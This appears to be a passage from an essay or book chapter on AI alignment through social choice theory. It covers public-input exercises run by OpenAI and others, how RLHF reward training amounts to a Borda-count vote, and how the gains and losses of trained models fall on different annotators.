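Also in 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to decide what rules AI systems should follow. The teams recruited their own participants, wrote their own questions and chose how to combine the answers, so there was no single electorate or ballot. OpenAI said at the outset that it did not intend the results to be binding. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, finds clear evidence that large AI companies have explored such methods but little sign that they have meaningfully adopted them.

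In February 2025, OpenAI reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour along with some proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, compared the views of about 1,000 people with the Model Spec. The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English.

OpenAI selected prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and used its models to produce four answers to each. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the rankings. Participants did not read or vote on the Model Spec. OpenAI also had a model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience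 and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI chose the prompts, and the Model Spec is vague enough that another model might have applied it differently. The model doing the ranking had also learned from earlier data on human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants' views for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec.

Researchers and a language model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority. Participants did not check the final wording.

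OpenAI had a good reason not to treat the rankings as final. Someone who likes a single persuasive political message may not be thinking about what would happen if a campaign sent millions of them, each tailored to its recipient. But the reviewers who could correct this mistake worked for OpenAI, which had also chosen the questions, and nobody outside the company could overrule them.

In March 2026, the public could still advise and criticise OpenAI but could not make it change a rule in its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The company says that public feedback has led to many changes. It has also published tests that outsiders can use to see where its models' behaviour departs from the Model Spec.

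*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that countries developing their own publicly backed models should draft, test and revise a constitution with citizens in repeated rounds. It argues that such a project has a democratic legitimacy that commercial AI lacks. An elected government does have a better claim than a company to make rules for its citizens. But the boundary problem arises again if people abroad use the model or suffer from its mistakes.

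### Electing the principles

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, point out that Collective Constitutional AI came with no formal guarantees about how it would treat participants. They suggest treating the choice of a constitution as a multi-winner election, like one for a city council. The principles are the candidates, and the winners form the constitution. Theorists have studied many methods for such elections and proved, for example, that some give sizeable minorities a fair share of the seats.

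Suppose 100 people are choosing ten principles for a constitution. Sixty of them approve only of one list of ten, and the other forty approve only of a different ten. If the ten principles with the most votes win, the constitution will be the majority's list. A proportional method would take six principles from the first list and four from the second. Group-aware consensus would give all twenty a score of about zero, since each has the support of only one group. If the ballot also contained ten bland principles that everybody approved of, all three methods would select those instead.

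Proportional representation makes more sense for a council than for a constitution, because council members who disagree can argue, bargain and vote after the election. If six principles in a constitution favour free expression and four favour protecting people from offence, the model must still decide whether to write a particular joke. One principle may affect thousands of conversations a day and another almost none, so a minority that got four of the ten principles could have far less than 40 per cent of the influence, or far more.

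Bachmann and colleagues also suggest testing a finished AI system by the standards we apply to voting rules. One is participation, which requires that nobody get a worse result by stating their preferences than by staying silent. They are wary of relying on anonymity, which requires treating everybody equally, because a system that ignores everybody would satisfy it. They recognise that people more affected by a decision may deserve more weight, and want the public to settle those weights too, perhaps through a council with expert advice, though somebody would then have to choose the council's members.

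### The vote inside preference training

Even a developer that never holds a public vote usually combines people's preferences when it trains a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model produces two answers to a prompt, and a person called an annotator picks the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers with high scores.

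The usual method assumes that if answers x and y have scores r(x) and r(y), a randomly chosen annotator prefers x with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))). The probability is 50 per cent if the scores are equal and 73 per cent if x scores 1 point higher. Training adjusts the scores to fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

When annotators disagree, these scores amount to the result of an election. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out a proof that, with unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the method ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does. At the best fit, each answer's predicted chance of beating a randomly chosen rival equals its actual chance. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted chance, so it must also win more often. An answer's average win rate is its Borda score on a different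 scale. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) adds that developers can end up using this voting rule even when they intend to take no position on how to combine people's preferences.

We can see this with the nine people whose ballots elected a different option under plurality voting, a runoff and the Borda count. If their options a, b and c are now three answers from a chatbot, training gives these scores:

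| Answer | First choices | Chance of beating a random rival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 44% | 0 |
| b | 2 | 61% | 0.45 |
| c | 3 | 44% | 0 |

Answer b gets the highest score because everyone ranks it first or second. Answers a and c get equal scores, although five of the nine people prefer c to a. Many developers first replace the annotators' choices on each pair with the majority's choice. This apparently minor step in preparing the data changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in majority votes. Under that rule, c finishes above a.

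The next stage of training can make the model give one answer almost every time, even if that answer's score is only slightly higher than the others. Suppose the language model originally gives each of the three answers equally often. The standard formula multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the developer pushes the model towards high scores. If β is 1, the model gives answer b 44 per cent of the time. If β is 10, it gives b 98 per cent of the time, although only two of the nine people like b best. A Borda count among human voters ends with a winner, but here the developer also decides, by choosing β, how often the model gives the winning answer.

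### What the scores leave out

The Borda count is sensitive to which options are on the ballot, and a language model can easily fill the ballot with paraphrases. Suppose three out of five annotators prefer answer x to answer y. We then add a slightly clumsier version of y, which everybody ranks just below y:

| Answer | Chance of beating a random rival, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| x | 60% | 60% |
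| y | 40% | 70% |
| Clumsier version of y | | 20% |

The reward model now scores y above x, although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours. To use it, the developer needs a way to measure similarity. An engineer may see two refusals that differ only in tone as near-duplicates, while the person who receives them may find them very different.

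Reward models can also violate the Pareto principle by scoring one answer above another that everyone prefers. This can't happen when every answer has its own separate score, but real reward models have to score answers that no annotator has seen, so they calculate scores from features the answers share. In the extreme case where length is the only feature and annotators usually prefer longer answers, the model will score the longer answer higher even when everyone prefers the shorter one. Real models use far more features, but one set of parameters still has to fit all the comparisons. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can reverse a unanimous preference in a broad class of training methods when scores are a weighted sum of fixed features.

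Comparisons between answers also don't show how strongly people feel. If annotators split evenly between two answers, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer one answer and half the other. One comparison from each person isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two are. How long someone takes to choose can also indicate how much they care. Both methods are much cheaper than the surveys of living conditions that Sen recommends, but they measure how people feel about a chatbot's answers, not how well their lives are going.

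Scores also force the answers into a single order when the annotators' majority preferences form a cycle. A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, trains the model to choose randomly among answers, with probabilities set so that annotators would not, on average, prefer any other mix. For a cycle like the one over the three division rules, the model would give each answer a third of the time. Random choice works when a chatbot is suggesting names for a cat, but users may reasonably object to it when the question is whether to help someone buy a weapon.

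### Who gains and who loses

We can't tell from a voting rule's formal properties which people it serves badly. To find out, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues calculate how much each person gains or loses from a trained model, compared with one that chooses between answers at random (*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, 2026).

Suppose a chatbot can answer a medical question bluntly or gently. A and B each gain 1 unit of welfare from a blunt answer instead of a gentle one, and C, who is ill, loses 5. Each of them always picks the answer they prefer. These are the average gains and losses under four ways of training the chatbot:

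| Training rule | Blunt answers | A and B, each | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the RLHF scores as fitted | 67% | +0.17 | −0.83 | −0.5 |
| Always give the higher-scoring answer | 100% | +0.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| Maximise total welfare | 0% | −0.5 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| Leave nobody worse off than random choice | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row reflects one of the paper's results. If the questions people ask are like the ones in training, ordinary RLHF has the same average effect on each person as picking an annotator at random for each question and giving the answer that annotator would choose. C loses because two of the three annotators are healthy. Pushing the chatbot harder towards high scores triples C's loss.

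In this example, protecting everyone from loss means that nobody gains. With more questions, the chatbot could be gentle about illness, which matters most to C, and do what A and B want on subjects C doesn't care about. Wojtowicz and colleagues examined a dataset in which 2,387 annotators had compared chatbot answers. Standard RLHF left some of them worse off than random choice would have, and so did maximising total welfare. Limiting how much anyone could lose reduced average welfare, and stricter limits reduced it further. Most of the reduction came from a small number of people whose preferences were hard to accommodate.

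These figures depend on comparing different people's gains. The researchers inferred each person's preferences from that person's choices, using a model in which stronger preferences produce more consistent choices. Someone who chooses erratically because the questions are confusing may therefore seem to care less than someone who chooses consistently. Arrow would have rejected such comparisons entirely. A defender of the method can reply that RLHF already imposes unmeasured losses on some people, and that even a rough estimate gives those people something specific to object to.

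The researchers accept that whoever sets the limits and weights has considerable power, and they don't say who that should be.

### Can a better voting method solve the problem?

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should use social choice theory to decide whose feedback to collect and how to combine it. Later work has strengthened their case. RLHF is already close to the Borda count, so a developer that ignores social choice theory still uses a voting rule but hasn't considered its faults. Bachmann and colleagues find that developers still rarely use explicit social choice methods in RLHF.

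The public exercises support Baum's objection that designers must make ethical choices whatever method they use. Anthropic's researchers decided to exclude people unfamiliar with AI, and OpenAI decided which prompts to show. Conitzer and his colleagues can accept this, because they argue that developers should make such decisions knowingly. Baum's point counts against a developer who presents the outcome as simply what the public wants, but it isn't a reason to prefer a developer who asks nobody, since that developer has also decided whose views count.

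Others doubt that ballots capture people's values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values. They proposed that an AI assistant follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A patient may prefer a doctor who hands out antibiotics on request and still agree that doctors shouldn't do so.

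The Meaning Alignment Institute, one of the teams OpenAI funded, tried to record people's values directly. A language model interviewed 500 Americans about how a chatbot should respond in difficult cases, such as a request for advice about abortion. It drew out what each person thought the chatbot should pay attention to. Other participants then judged whether one person's value was wiser than another's in that situation. About 89 per cent of participants said the process had represented them well. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had designated them as experts.

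This method collects reasons that an agree-or-disagree vote would miss. But it still counts people's judgements about which value is wiser, and a shared prejudice could distort those as easily as any others. A high approval rating for the process also doesn't show that it found the wiser values.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) also tries to derive principles from people's reasons and values. In its study, 51 people compared two constitutions produced by different algorithms, once for themselves and once for governing AI behaviour across the United States. Asking both questions is a simple improvement on ballots that don't show whether a vote expresses a personal wish or a judgement about what suits everyone. People may still give the same answer to both because they favour their own tastes.

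### Choosing without knowing who benefits

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to reduce the influence of self-interest by changing what people knew when they chose a principle for an AI assistant. Across five experiments, 2,508 participants each played a game with three computer-controlled players, in which everyone gathered wood from their own field. Some fields had many trees and others few. The assistant could help players under one of two principles. The first was to maximise the group's total harvest, which meant helping mostly in the dense fields. The second was to give priority to the worst-off players.

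Compared with participants who knew which field they had, those who didn't know were more likely to prioritize the worst off and to explain their choice in terms of fairness. Neither attitudes to risk nor politics adequately explained the difference. Those who hadn't known were also more likely to keep their choice once they learned their position, even when changing it would have benefited them.

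Weidinger's participants had only two principles to choose from, and neither included a guaranteed minimum, which most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose. Participants who wanted the assistant to rescue any player in serious trouble and otherwise maximise the harvest could not choose that. This may be why the study appears to support Rawls more than Frohlich and Oppenheimer's did.

The experiments suggest that exercises like Anthropic's and OpenAI's could ask people to choose rules without knowing how those rules would affect them. The exercises asked for people's views without hiding this, and hiding it would be harder for a chatbot than for a game. Everyone in the game wanted wood, so the worst-off player was the one with the fewest trees. A chatbot's answer about medicine might help one user, mislead another and endanger someone who has never used it. The organisers would first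 have to describe the positions people could be in and decide which was the worst.
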